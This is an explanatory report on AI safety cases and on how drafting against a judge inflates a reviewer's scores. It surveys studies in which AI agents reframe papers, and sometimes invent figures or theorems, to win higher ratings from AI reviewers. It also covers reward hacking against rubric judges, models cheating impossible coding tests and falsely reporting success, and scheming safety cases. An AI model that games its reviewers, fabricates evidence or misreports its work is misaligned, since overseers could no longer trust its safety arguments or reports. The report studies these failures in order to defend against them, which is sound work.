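# Separate, rotating and diverse reviewers for AI safety arguments

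## Why approval can stop tracking soundness, and three measures against it

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The nuclear, aviation, rail and car industries have used safety cases for decades to show regulators that systems such as reactors and brakes are fit for use. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt them formally, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). They are new to artificial intelligence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued for applying them to the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety policies of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for them.

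Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in their sketch of a case, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are the reasons the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. The system is presumed unsafe, and the author has to persuade the reader otherwise, so neither a set of test results nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case on its own.

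The developer usually writes the safety case because it knows the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, and a board or regulator makes the decision. Sometimes one body does both. The approving reviewer is the person, model or panel that decides whether the case passes.

In practice, the text goes back and forth between the writer and reviewers. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), describes this process as a loop. The writer sends the case to a red team, a group whose job is to attack it, and the red team either approves it or returns it with feedback. Anthropic (2025) followed a similar process for its pilot risk report. It sent a draft to an internal team and the outside evaluator METR, then edited the text in response to both reviews and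 in coordination with the reviewers. It wrote that the edits were mainly to clarify the situation as it stood. Careful writing normally works this way, and it improves the document because reviewers catch real mistakes.

The loop becomes a problem when the author can repeat it many times with little effort, which language models have made possible. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so automating the work is appealing. In an early trial, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 produce elements of safety cases and warned that its arguments could contain inaccuracies or falsehoods. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested models as reviewers. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, a kind of rubric (a written list of criteria against which a judge scores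 a text), and had four models, all since overtaken by newer ones, review cases from healthcare, car making and computing. Most gave fairly good reviews, but the models sometimes invented details or made comments too generic to help, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

Yu and colleagues point to a long-standing complaint in the field that human reviewers of a very large case must find the argument in hundreds of pages, and that some give up and comment on the presentation instead. If a reviewer judges a case by its presentation, an author who wants approval will work on that. Feakins and colleagues call a case "paper safety" when it has become bureaucratic rubber-stamping.

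### How a flaw survives the rewording

The general problem is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). A reviewer's approval is a decent measure of soundness as long as nobody has shaped the text to obtain it.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. One premise is that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives counter-examples to this premise, in which accidents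 caused severe harm without any stealth. In August 2012 an erroneous code deployment at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

The other half is invented and does not describe how Google DeepMind wrote its case. Suppose an author shows this premise to a drafting judge, a person or model whose scores or comments the author uses while writing. The judge marks it down as too sweeping. The author changes it to say that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled insiders, and the score rises. The judge asks for support, so the author adds a reference to expert opinion and a paragraph that mentions threat modelling, and the score rises again. In the next version, the author moves the premise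 into a subordinate clause halfway down a long section. By the tenth draft the judge approves, although the premise is still false and Knight Capital is still a counter-example.

Optimization pressure is how hard the author searches for a version that scores well, for instance how many drafts they try. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that doesn't come from improved soundness. In the example, the whole gain is inflation. In real revision, some of the gain is usually genuine, which makes inflation hard to detect from the score alone.

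Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a setting where they could know the right answer. They used a large reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, as the "gold standard" in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used an imitation's scores to select a language model's answers or to train the language model. As they optimized harder for the imitation's score, that score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one the imitation scored highest, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β depend on the imitation. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the test to n = 60,000. The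 answers were responses to everyday instructions, so the numbers do not carry over to safety cases. The shape of the curve is still a warning, because an author who watches only the judge's score cannot tell whether the text is already past the peak.

### Why AI authors may make it worse

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the fullest argument that this threatens AI safety assessments. It considers a plan under which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming and can take the form of a safety case. The paper assumes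 throughout that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, so its argument does not depend on malice.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards of success. Others do not, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some of these. Bowkis and colleagues call this last group hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Safety assessment depends on at least two of them. Researchers can't deploy a possibly dangerous model just to see whether it causes a disaster, so they use indirect measures, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much these reveal about the danger. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are connected.

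Optimization pressure can also stop approval from tracking soundness. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges. It pushes out the mistakes they spot but leaves, and may even reward, the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A text could contain fewer mistakes than a human-written one and still be more dangerous to approve, because a review that finds no mistakes is weaker evidence that the text is sound.

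Bowkis and colleagues add several reasons why reviewers would struggle more with AI-written research than with human-written research. Agents make mistakes that people would not, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. They produce so much text that reviewers feel pressure to hurry. Eventually their arguments may rest on concepts that no human can follow. Their errors are also correlated, because agents with the same weights, training data and training process tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is safe look reassuring if they are treated as independent. But if all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they offer far less support than ten independent papers would, and an assessment that overlooks this will be overconfident even if no single paper contains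 an error. Human reviewers also share systematic biases, which limits the benefit of replacing one reviewer with another.

Science normally recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea. Physicists had time to correct the mistake, but if a safety assessment is over-optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, and there may be no chance to correct it afterwards.

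Bowkis and colleagues think the field instead needs agents that perform these tasks reliably the first time, and they see two candidate routes. One is generalization, which means training the agent on related tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over. But nobody can confirm that it has carried over without being able to judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, a family of methods that break a judgment too hard for a human into smaller ones that a human can make, for example through a debate between two AI systems. Some of the smaller judgments remain fuzzy, though, and existing methods have no good way to combine correlated, uncertain answers. Bowkis and colleagues also mention more ordinary improvements, such as choosing and training judges carefully or adding adversarial review, but expect them to fall short because human judgment is limited. The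 measures in this report belong with those ordinary improvements.

The argument so far rests on reasoning and examples. The figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite concern simpler misbehavior. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will produce false reports of success, but they don't measure how often a false safety case gets past a reviewer, or how much that rate rises with each round of revision. Bowkis and colleagues list as future work an experiment that would come closer, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them.

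The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He agrees that evaluation is a serious obstacle even when models are not scheming, but thinks its severity depends on the kind of research. Much alignment work consists of experiments and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main check is humans thinking about it. Carlsmith also notes that people often have separate evidence that their human colleagues are honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

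A safety case contains test results, which a reviewer can check by rerunning the test, and conclusions about deployment, which depend on judgment and wording. The review by Barrett and colleagues shows where the line between the two can fall. They judged that Google DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but weak support to the broader claim that it lacks such stealth in actual deployment. An author polishing for approval has the most room to make the argument more persuasive without making it sounder in the step from the test to deployment.

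### The three measures

The three measures protect a reviewer's existing judgment from the author's search for arguments that will be approved, but they don't make the reviewer better at recognizing a sound argument.

A held-out reviewer is one whose verdicts played no part in writing the argument. This measure gives such a reviewer the power of approval and limits the drafting judge to helping with drafts. Machine learning also uses held-out checks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward-model score is not enough and calls for a final check against held-out human judgments, among other tests. Whether a reviewer is held-out depends on what the author has already learned from them, so a reviewer from another organization may not qualify. METR was outside Anthropic when it commented on the 2025 draft, but it was no longer held-out for that text once Anthropic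 had revised it in response. A familiar reviewer can still be critical. METR (2026) had reviewed the company's work before and still found that the section on automated research and development in a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Rotation means changing the reviewer, or the criteria applied, from one round or case to the next. Diversity means using reviewers who differ from one another, often together on a panel that combines their verdicts by a stated rule such as the mean, a majority or unanimity. Models from one family, meaning one developer's models with common data, design or training methods, add little diversity. Even on a mixed panel, nine judges may be equivalent to only about two independent votes, as the section on panels of different models explains. Human panels also have to work to keep their judgments independent.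 The six reviewers under Barrett took on parts of the analysis individually before discussing them as a group, to avoid group-think, and one round of review took them about four person-months.

Using diverse reviewers is easily confused with using held-out ones. A mixed panel that the author consults on every draft is diverse but not held-out, while a single expert who reads the case once, at the end, is held-out but adds no diversity. A newly rotated reviewer is held-out only until the author receives their first comments.

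Limited feedback restricts what the author learns from a rejection. The reviewer might return only a yes or no, without scores or comments, or accept only a few submissions. Each informative rejection makes the approving reviewer a little more like a judge used during drafting. The section on test sets and leaderboards covers this kind of repeated submission. The drawback is that authors also use feedback to fix real flaws, as the AI Security Institute's loop shows, and an author who hears only "no" may not know that Knight Capital is the problem.

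### Two kinds of error and a hundred wordings

A small model shows how much a change of reviewer can be expected to remove. Write a reviewer's score for a text as

score = soundness + shared error + reviewer-specific error.

Shared error is a mistake that different reviewers make on the same text, such as trusting a confident tone. Reviewer-specific error is a mistake peculiar to one reviewer, such as favoring numbered lists. Reviewers do differ in their judgments. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), which concerns objections that language models write to safety cases, cites an earlier test in which two safety experts rated such objections and showed low agreement on their quality.

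Suppose the two errors are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, and that their variances add up to 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of a reviewer's total error. The author writes 100 wordings of the case without changing its content, shows them all to the drafting judge and keeps the one that scores highest. All 100 are equally sound, so the winner is the wording with the largest error in its favor.

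The drafting judge's score overstates the case by about 2.5 standard deviations, although every wording means the same thing. This is the average of the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, which the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists as 2.51, compared with 1.54 for 10 draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that can replace the table, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which yields about 2.50 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

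The winning text then goes to a held-out reviewer, whose errors correlate at ρ with the drafting judge's. A fraction ρ of the inflation survives.

1. The two reviewers have only the shared error in common, so the covariance of their errors is the variance of the shared error. Each reviewer's total error has variance 1, so this covariance is also the correlation. The shared error therefore has variance ρ, and the reviewer-specific error has variance 1 − ρ.
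2. Selection acts on the sum of the two errors and cannot tell them apart. For normal variables, the expected part of the sum that comes from the shared error is its share of the variance, ρ / (ρ + 1 − ρ) = ρ. Gao and colleagues use the same formula for a true reward plus noise, and describe the optimization as dividing itself between the two in proportion to their variances.
3. The held-out reviewer repeats the shared error but not the drafting judge's private one. The held-out reviewer's own private error played no part in the selection, so it averages zero. What remains is ρ times the original inflation.

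| Wordings tried | Drafting judge | Held-out reviewer, correlation 0.8 | Held-out reviewer, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

*Expected score inflation, in standard deviations of a reviewer's error.*

Inflation grows slowly with the number of wordings the author tries. Going from 10 wordings to 100 adds one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 more. At a correlation of 0.4, handing approval to a held-out reviewer reduces inflation as much as cutting the author from 100 wordings to 4, but at 0.8 it is only equivalent to a cut to about 28.

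Suppose a flawed safety case merits a score two standard deviations below the pass mark. If the author submits it once without polishing it, it passes about 2% of the time. If the author uses a judge to pick the best of 100 wordings, and the same judge decides approval, it passes about 90% of the time. If approval is instead decided by a separate reviewer who played no part in the drafting, the pass rate depends on how strongly that reviewer's scores correlate with the drafting judge's. It is about 14% at a correlation of 0.4 and about 50% at 0.8.

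A held-out reviewer removes the reviewer-specific part of the inflation but leaves the part that reviewers share. Diversity lowers ρ, and a mixed panel that serves as the drafting judge also averages away some of the private errors before the author can exploit them. Limited feedback shrinks both parts by reducing the number of wordings the author can usefully try. Changing reviewers does not catch an error that every available reviewer makes.

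The values 0.4 and 0.8 are illustrative, and nobody obtained them by testing reviewers of safety cases. The relevant correlation, ρ, is also hard to measure because it concerns judges' errors across different wordings of the same content. Ordinary figures for agreement between judges cannot substitute for it, since two judges may agree well on which cases are good because both respond to soundness, and still have quite different tastes in phrasing.

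The count of 100 is also idealized. Paraphrases from one language model resemble one another, so 100 of them may offer only as much variety as 20 independent drafts. But revising in response to comments is more effective than drawing at random, so an author who does this could pass 2.5 standard deviations in far fewer than 100 drafts.

Selecting on noise is only one form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it regressional Goodhart and also describes extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect and errors were normally distributed, optimizing the measure harder would never lead to worse results on the goal. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell, so something else must have contributed. A safety author who is allowed to change the content as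 well as the wording could also do real damage, for instance by deleting an honest caveat that the judge keeps marking down.

The bell curve is the assumption that matters most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that optimizing the measure improves the goal when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. Reviewers may well make such errors, since a single odd phrase can sometimes secure a language model's full approval. The surviving share then no longer equals the correlation. A held-out reviewer removes more of the inflation than the table suggests if the extreme errors are peculiar to one reviewer, because the winning draft will have won mostly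 through those errors, and removes less if reviewers share them.

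## Papers rewritten to please AI reviewers: what a change of reviewer removes

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they revised a safety case to satisfy one AI reviewer and then gave it to another. They have done roughly that with scientific papers, where AI reviewing is already common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Detection software had marked 21% of them as entirely AI-written. An author who expects an AI reviewer has an incentive to find out which wording raises its scores, and can do so without running any new experiments. The author in the invented Knight Capital example was in the same position.

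### Eight rounds of revision with the results frozen

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, ran the experiment that most resembles an author revising a safety case. They collected more than 500 recent, unpublished papers, so that the reviewing models were unlikely to have been trained on them, and left out those that already scored very well or very badly.

They divided each paper into three zones. The author could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as the rewrite added no unsupported scientific claims. The author could also reword and reorder the descriptions of methods and the analysis of results, but had to keep their factual content. Data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results could not change.

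The reviewers were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, all since surpassed by stronger models. Each reviewer received the finished PDF and the official ICLR instructions, which ask for a rating from 1 to 10, where 6 is just above the bar for acceptance.

An AI agent running on the same model as the reviewer rewrote the paper. It started from three reviews of the original, picked out the recurring complaints and compliments, planned edits in response, revised the text and collected three new reviews. A new version replaced the best one so far only if it scored higher on a combined measure, based mostly on the average rating, and the criticism had not become much harsher. The agent had up to eight rounds. The same reviewer judged the drafts and gave the final score, so drafting and approval were not separate.

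Scores rose by 1.21 points out of 10 on average, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Sonnet 4's average score rose the most, from 3.80 to 5.27. Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.18 to 5.42, and GPT-5-mini's from 5.12 to 6.03. The average score from each Claude model was still below 6, although some papers reached it.

Some of the gain in ratings is luck, because an agent that keeps the highest-rated of eight versions tends to pick one that was rated too high by chance. The repeated reviews allow a rough estimate of this effect. Sonnet 4's ratings of the same text had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard deviation for an average of three is about 0.16. The best of eight such averages would be about 0.23 too high even if the text never improved, which is about a sixth of Sonnet 4's gain. The share is similar for GPT-5-mini and smaller for Sonnet 4.5, so most of the gain comes from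 the edits.

The edits that worked best changed how a reader would understand the paper's contribution and its place in the field. Rounds that included the two most effective kinds of reframing produced a new best version 49% and 45% of the time, compared with less than 30% for rounds that included sentence or formatting edits. Rounds usually combined several edits, so these percentages are only a rough measure of each edit's effect.

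The gain in score also depended on the amount of searching. On a subset of papers reviewed by Sonnet 4, a single rewrite after one set of reviews raised the score by 0.33 points, and eight rounds confined to the abstract raised it by 0.46. An agent that revised the whole paper for eight rounds, using a standard set of improvements and not trying to beat the reviewer, raised it by 0.90. The full search raised it by 1.53. The 0.90 gain is worrying for safety cases because an author who isn't trying to game the reviewer could achieve it just by taking every review seriously.

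### The same papers under another reviewer

Yang and colleagues then gave some of the finished papers to models that had played no part in the revision, which directly tests a held-out reviewer. Each row of the table has the same approving reviewer throughout. The second column shows the gain when the author drafted against that same model, and the other columns show the gain when the author drafted against a different one. The brackets show the share of the gain that survived.

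| Approving reviewer | Drafted against the same model | Drafted against the other Claude model | Drafted against a model from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.93 (85%) | 0.93 (41%), GPT-5-mini |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.20 | 1.07 (89%) | 0.13 (11%), GPT-5-mini |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | – | 0.53 (66%), Sonnet 4; 0.67 (84%), Sonnet 4.5 |

*Mean score gain in points out of 10. The percentages divide each gain by the matched gain in the same row.*

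When different Claude models rewrote and reviewed the papers, 87% of the gain remained on average. When the two models came from different families, the average was about 50%. On these figures, a developer that drafts with one of its own models and approves with another would remove only about an eighth of the gain.

The cross-family average combines two very different results. Papers revised against a Claude model kept about three quarters of the gain when GPT-5-mini approved them, while papers revised against GPT-5-mini kept only about a quarter when a Claude model approved them. This may be because GPT-5-mini was the weaker writer. The agent always ran on the same model as its drafting judge, so changing that judge also changed the author.

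A simple correction is possible if the gain is the product of the writer's skill, the approving reviewer's sensitivity (how easily its score moves), and a factor for the mismatch between the drafting judge and the approving reviewer. For two models, the product of their two mismatched gains is divided by the product of their two matched gains. Each writer's skill and each reviewer's sensitivity then cancel, because they appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The square root of the result is the mismatch factor, which is the share of the gain that remains after a change of reviewer.

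- Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5: √(1.93 × 1.07 / (2.27 × 1.20)) = 0.87
- Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini: √(0.93 × 0.53 / (2.27 × 0.80)) = 0.52
- Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini: √(0.13 × 0.67 / (1.20 × 0.80)) = 0.30

The same-family figure hardly changes, and the cross-family share drops to between a third and a half. These results happen to be close to the correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 that illustrated the two-error model.

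Yang and colleagues also changed the rubric while keeping the same reviewer. They had Sonnet 4.5 judge papers revised under ICLR's instructions, using the instructions of two other large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The gain was 1.20 points under ICLR's rubric, 0.60 under NeurIPS's and 0.53 under ICML's. ICLR's scale runs from 1 to 10 and the other two run from 1 to 6, so these gains are 13%, 12% and 11% of the available range. This conversion is crude, because a step on one scale may not mean the same as a step on another. Still, a new rubric of the same general kind seems to remove far less of the gain than a reviewer from another model family does.

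Checking with a held-out model adds only three reviews per paper to the revision loop's maximum of 27. The harder problem is that reviewers differ in strictness. Before any revision, Sonnet 4 gave the full set of papers an average score of 3.80, and GPT-5-mini gave them 5.12. If GPT-5-mini replaced Sonnet 4 as the approving reviewer and the pass mark stayed the same, the average would rise by 1.32 points, a larger increase than eight rounds of rewriting achieved. Each new reviewer therefore needs its own pass mark, set using cases whose soundness is already known. Conferences have thousands of past decisions to calibrate against, but there are very few for frontier AI safety cases.

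### How much weight the transfer figures can bear

The test used a small subset of the papers. Every gain in the table, and under the other rubrics, is a multiple of one fifteenth, rounded to two decimals. Fifteen whole-number score changes, such as from five papers with three reviews each, would produce that pattern. If so, the 0.13 gain for Sonnet 4.5 is a net rise of two points across fifteen reviews, and a different rating in one or two of them could have erased or doubled it. The subset was also unusually easy to improve for Sonnet 4, whose matched gain was 2.27 there and 1.47 on the full set. The gap between same-family and cross-family reviewers is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

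Self-preference may also account for part of what disappeared with a new reviewer. Language models tend to rate text from their own model more highly, regardless of feedback, and in every matched case the reviewer was judging prose that its own model had written. A cleaner design would keep the writer constant and change only the drafting judge. If self-preference is the main cause, having a different model do the writing would help as much as changing the reviewer.

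The revisions may also have changed the papers' content. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. They rated five aspects from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved), and a pair counted as preserved if it averaged at least 80% of the maximum. Only 20 of the 30 pairs passed. Experimental setup scored 1.93 and method 1.87, but conclusions and main claims scored 0.97, which is about "partially different". Yang and colleagues read this as a sign that the core content survived and only the framing changed. That reading is generous, because a paper that draws a stronger conclusion from the same data has changed in a way that a good reviewer should notice and mark down.

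When a paper had a concrete experimental gap, such as tests on a single dataset, this method still raised its score, but only to around 5.0 to 5.5, below the bar for acceptance. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The reviewers still gave some weight to missing evidence, however the text described it.

### Smaller gains in other studies

Baumann and colleagues call this kind of rewriting "paper laundering". In their version, a language model receives a paper's full source and one AI review, then rewrites the paper once, without any search, to raise its score. Each rewrite costs about $0.25. They tested this on 60 ICLR papers with two GPT models as writers, four versions of the instruction, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewers. The mean gain was 0.45 points out of 10. When Yang and colleagues repeated the method with Claude models, the gains were 0.33 and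 0.25 points.

The scores Claude gave also rose, though generally by less than GPT's, so text written by one model family can raise the scores given by another. But it is unclear whether Claude ever scored a paper revised from another model's review, which a real held-out test would require. The rewriting was much less restrained than in the eight-round experiment. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a new theorem without a proof in the original, so some of the 0.45 may come from fabrication.

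Their comparison of the reviews suggests why so much of a gain can survive a change of model. They measured how similar the weaknesses and questions were in two reviews of the same paper, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs of AI reviews averaged 0.84 and pairs of human reviews 0.66, so a second AI reviewer will often raise objections that the author has already revised the paper to avoid. But the measure picks up similar wording as well as similar substance, and the AI reviewers all worked from one fixed prompt, which makes them look more alike than they might otherwise.

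*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a weaker effect in a much larger experiment. It used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third were rejected papers, which most such datasets lack. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited the papers for ten rounds. When only cosmetic edits were allowed, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one.

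Many scores also changed without any edits. When Hatzel and colleagues had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly, 27% went up and 28% went down. The edits therefore moved the difference between the share of papers that rose and the share that fell from about −1 percentage point to +14. The effect was statistically significant but small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and somewhat larger for rejected papers, at 0.32. Allowing the model to fabricate evidence didn't help, with 36% of papers rising and 28% falling. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that invented material made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much.

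Two differences in design probably explain most of the gap between this result and the 1.21 points. The editor in *Review Arcade* revised in response to comments and carried each accepted edit forward whether or not the score had risen, while the agent in the eight-round experiment searched for higher scores and kept only the edits that raised them. The reviewers also differed in consistency. When Qwen reviewed the same paper three times with the prompt used in the loop, its scores disagreed for 79% of papers. An author learns little from scores that change that often when the paper hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues had more consistent reviewers and averaged three reviews at every step.

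Hatzel and colleagues also report that their "default" prompt, which they say borrows heavily from the paper-laundering prompt, had no significant effect. In their appendix, however, the prompt that opens almost word for word like the paper-laundering prompt is labelled "constrained", and that setting worked. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Review Arcade* does not establish what a change of reviewer removes, because the edited papers were never shown to another model or to a person.

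None of this work establishes how much of a gain is inflation. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *LLM-REVal*, which simulated a conference where DeepSeek models wrote, reviewed and revised papers. Papers that scored below 6 were revised in response to their reviews, and after one round the human-written ones had gained 0.36 points and the AI-written ones 0.30. Because these papers were selected for their low scores, a second review would probably have raised their average a little even without revision.

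After the 22 AI-written papers were revised for an AI reviewer, people checked them against the original criticisms. The revisions improved 81 of the 174 problems that rewording could fix (47%) and left the rest no better than before.

A real improvement should impress any competent reviewer, so the part of a gain that survives a change of reviewer reflects both merit and errors the reviewers share. If a quarter of a gain is genuine and half of the total survives with a held-out reviewer, then half of what remains is deserved, and the inflation has fallen from three quarters of the original gain to one quarter. The change of reviewer has removed two thirds of the inflation, although the transfer table shows the gain falling by only half.

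### From a conference paper to a safety case

In a scientific paper, the agent could freely rewrite the passages around the result. In a safety case, the equivalent passages include the inference from tests to deployment, which is much of the argument, so freezing the data protects less of a safety case than of a paper. The low rating for preserved conclusions is also more worrying in a safety case, because the conclusion is what the reviewer approves.

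A safety case also differs from a paper in that it has to reach a fixed pass mark, so any inflation of its score brings it closer to approval. Papers compete for a limited number of places, so if every author inflates their score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

An overall rating suits papers, because strengths can make up for weaknesses, but it suits safety cases poorly, because a single false premise can make the whole argument fail. Yang and colleagues found that their agent increased praise more reliably than it softened criticism. Praise increased in 86% of rounds, while criticism eased in 68% and became harsher in the other 32%. In 16% of the rounds that raised the overall score, criticism got worse but the extra praise outweighed it. If the approving reviewer had decided on the most serious unresolved objection and ignored the overall score, extra praise could not have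 made up for harsher criticism.

Changing the reviewer would not be a complete defense. In one paper that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the rating rose from 3 to 6 on unchanged data. Of six weaknesses in the original review, three vanished and three became milder, although the authors had fixed none of them experimentally. The soundness rating also rose, from 2 to 3 out of 4, so asking for a soundness score alongside the others isn't enough. Yang and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having the reviewer judge soundness first, from the methods, experiments and results alone, and look at the writing afterwards. For a safety case, this might mean giving the reviewer the claims and the evidence before the prose that connects them.

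Reviewers of safety cases can question the author, ask for raw data and rerun a test, while the models in these experiments read a document once and scored it. But the reviewers also face a far longer document, and its author may be using stronger models than any tested here.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies asked human reviewers to score both the original and the revised version of a paper as they would a normal submission. Hatzel and colleagues call for this experiment. Baumann and colleagues argue that tricks that work on one human reviewer won't work on the next, because human judgments vary widely. In their sample, the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.14, compared with 0.49 for two AI reviewers. But these figures measure ordinary agreement across different papers, and two experts could disagree about almost every paper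 they read and still both be swayed by a confident tone.

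## Training against one judge while a separate panel checks

Training a language model on a judge's scores puts far more pressure on the judge than eight rounds of rewriting do. The judge may grade a million answers, and the model shifts toward whatever scores well. Researchers can save the model at every stage of training and have a held-out panel grade its answers, which shows when the panel stops agreeing with the judge.

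The usual method for open-ended questions is rubric-based reinforcement learning. Each question has its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms". The model being trained writes several answers to each question, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. An answer's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. The training algorithm then makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

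In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how a held-out panel's verdicts change as a model trains against one judge. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The team, from the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. They ran the training in each subject twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one that costs much more to run. Both judges were OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B respectively. The held-out panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the training did not use its verdicts. With 16 answers per question and five passes through the questions, each medical judge graded about a million answers.

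### How many new credits the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the current model answer 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and measured what share of them the whole panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over every criterion of every test question. Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion and 0 otherwise.

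For example, a rubric might have five criteria with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. At one checkpoint the judge credits only the first, for a reward of 5/15. At the next it also credits the criteria worth 4, 3 and 1, and the reward rises to 13/15. All three panel members reject the credit for the criterion worth 3, because it requires an explanation and the answer only mentions the topic. Two of them also reject the credit for the criterion worth 4, but the third accepts it, so it does not count as wrong. The new credits total 8, of which the panel unanimously rejects 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Under a majority rule it would be 7/8, or 87.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

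| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

*Agreement is the share of criteria on which the judge matched the panel's majority.*

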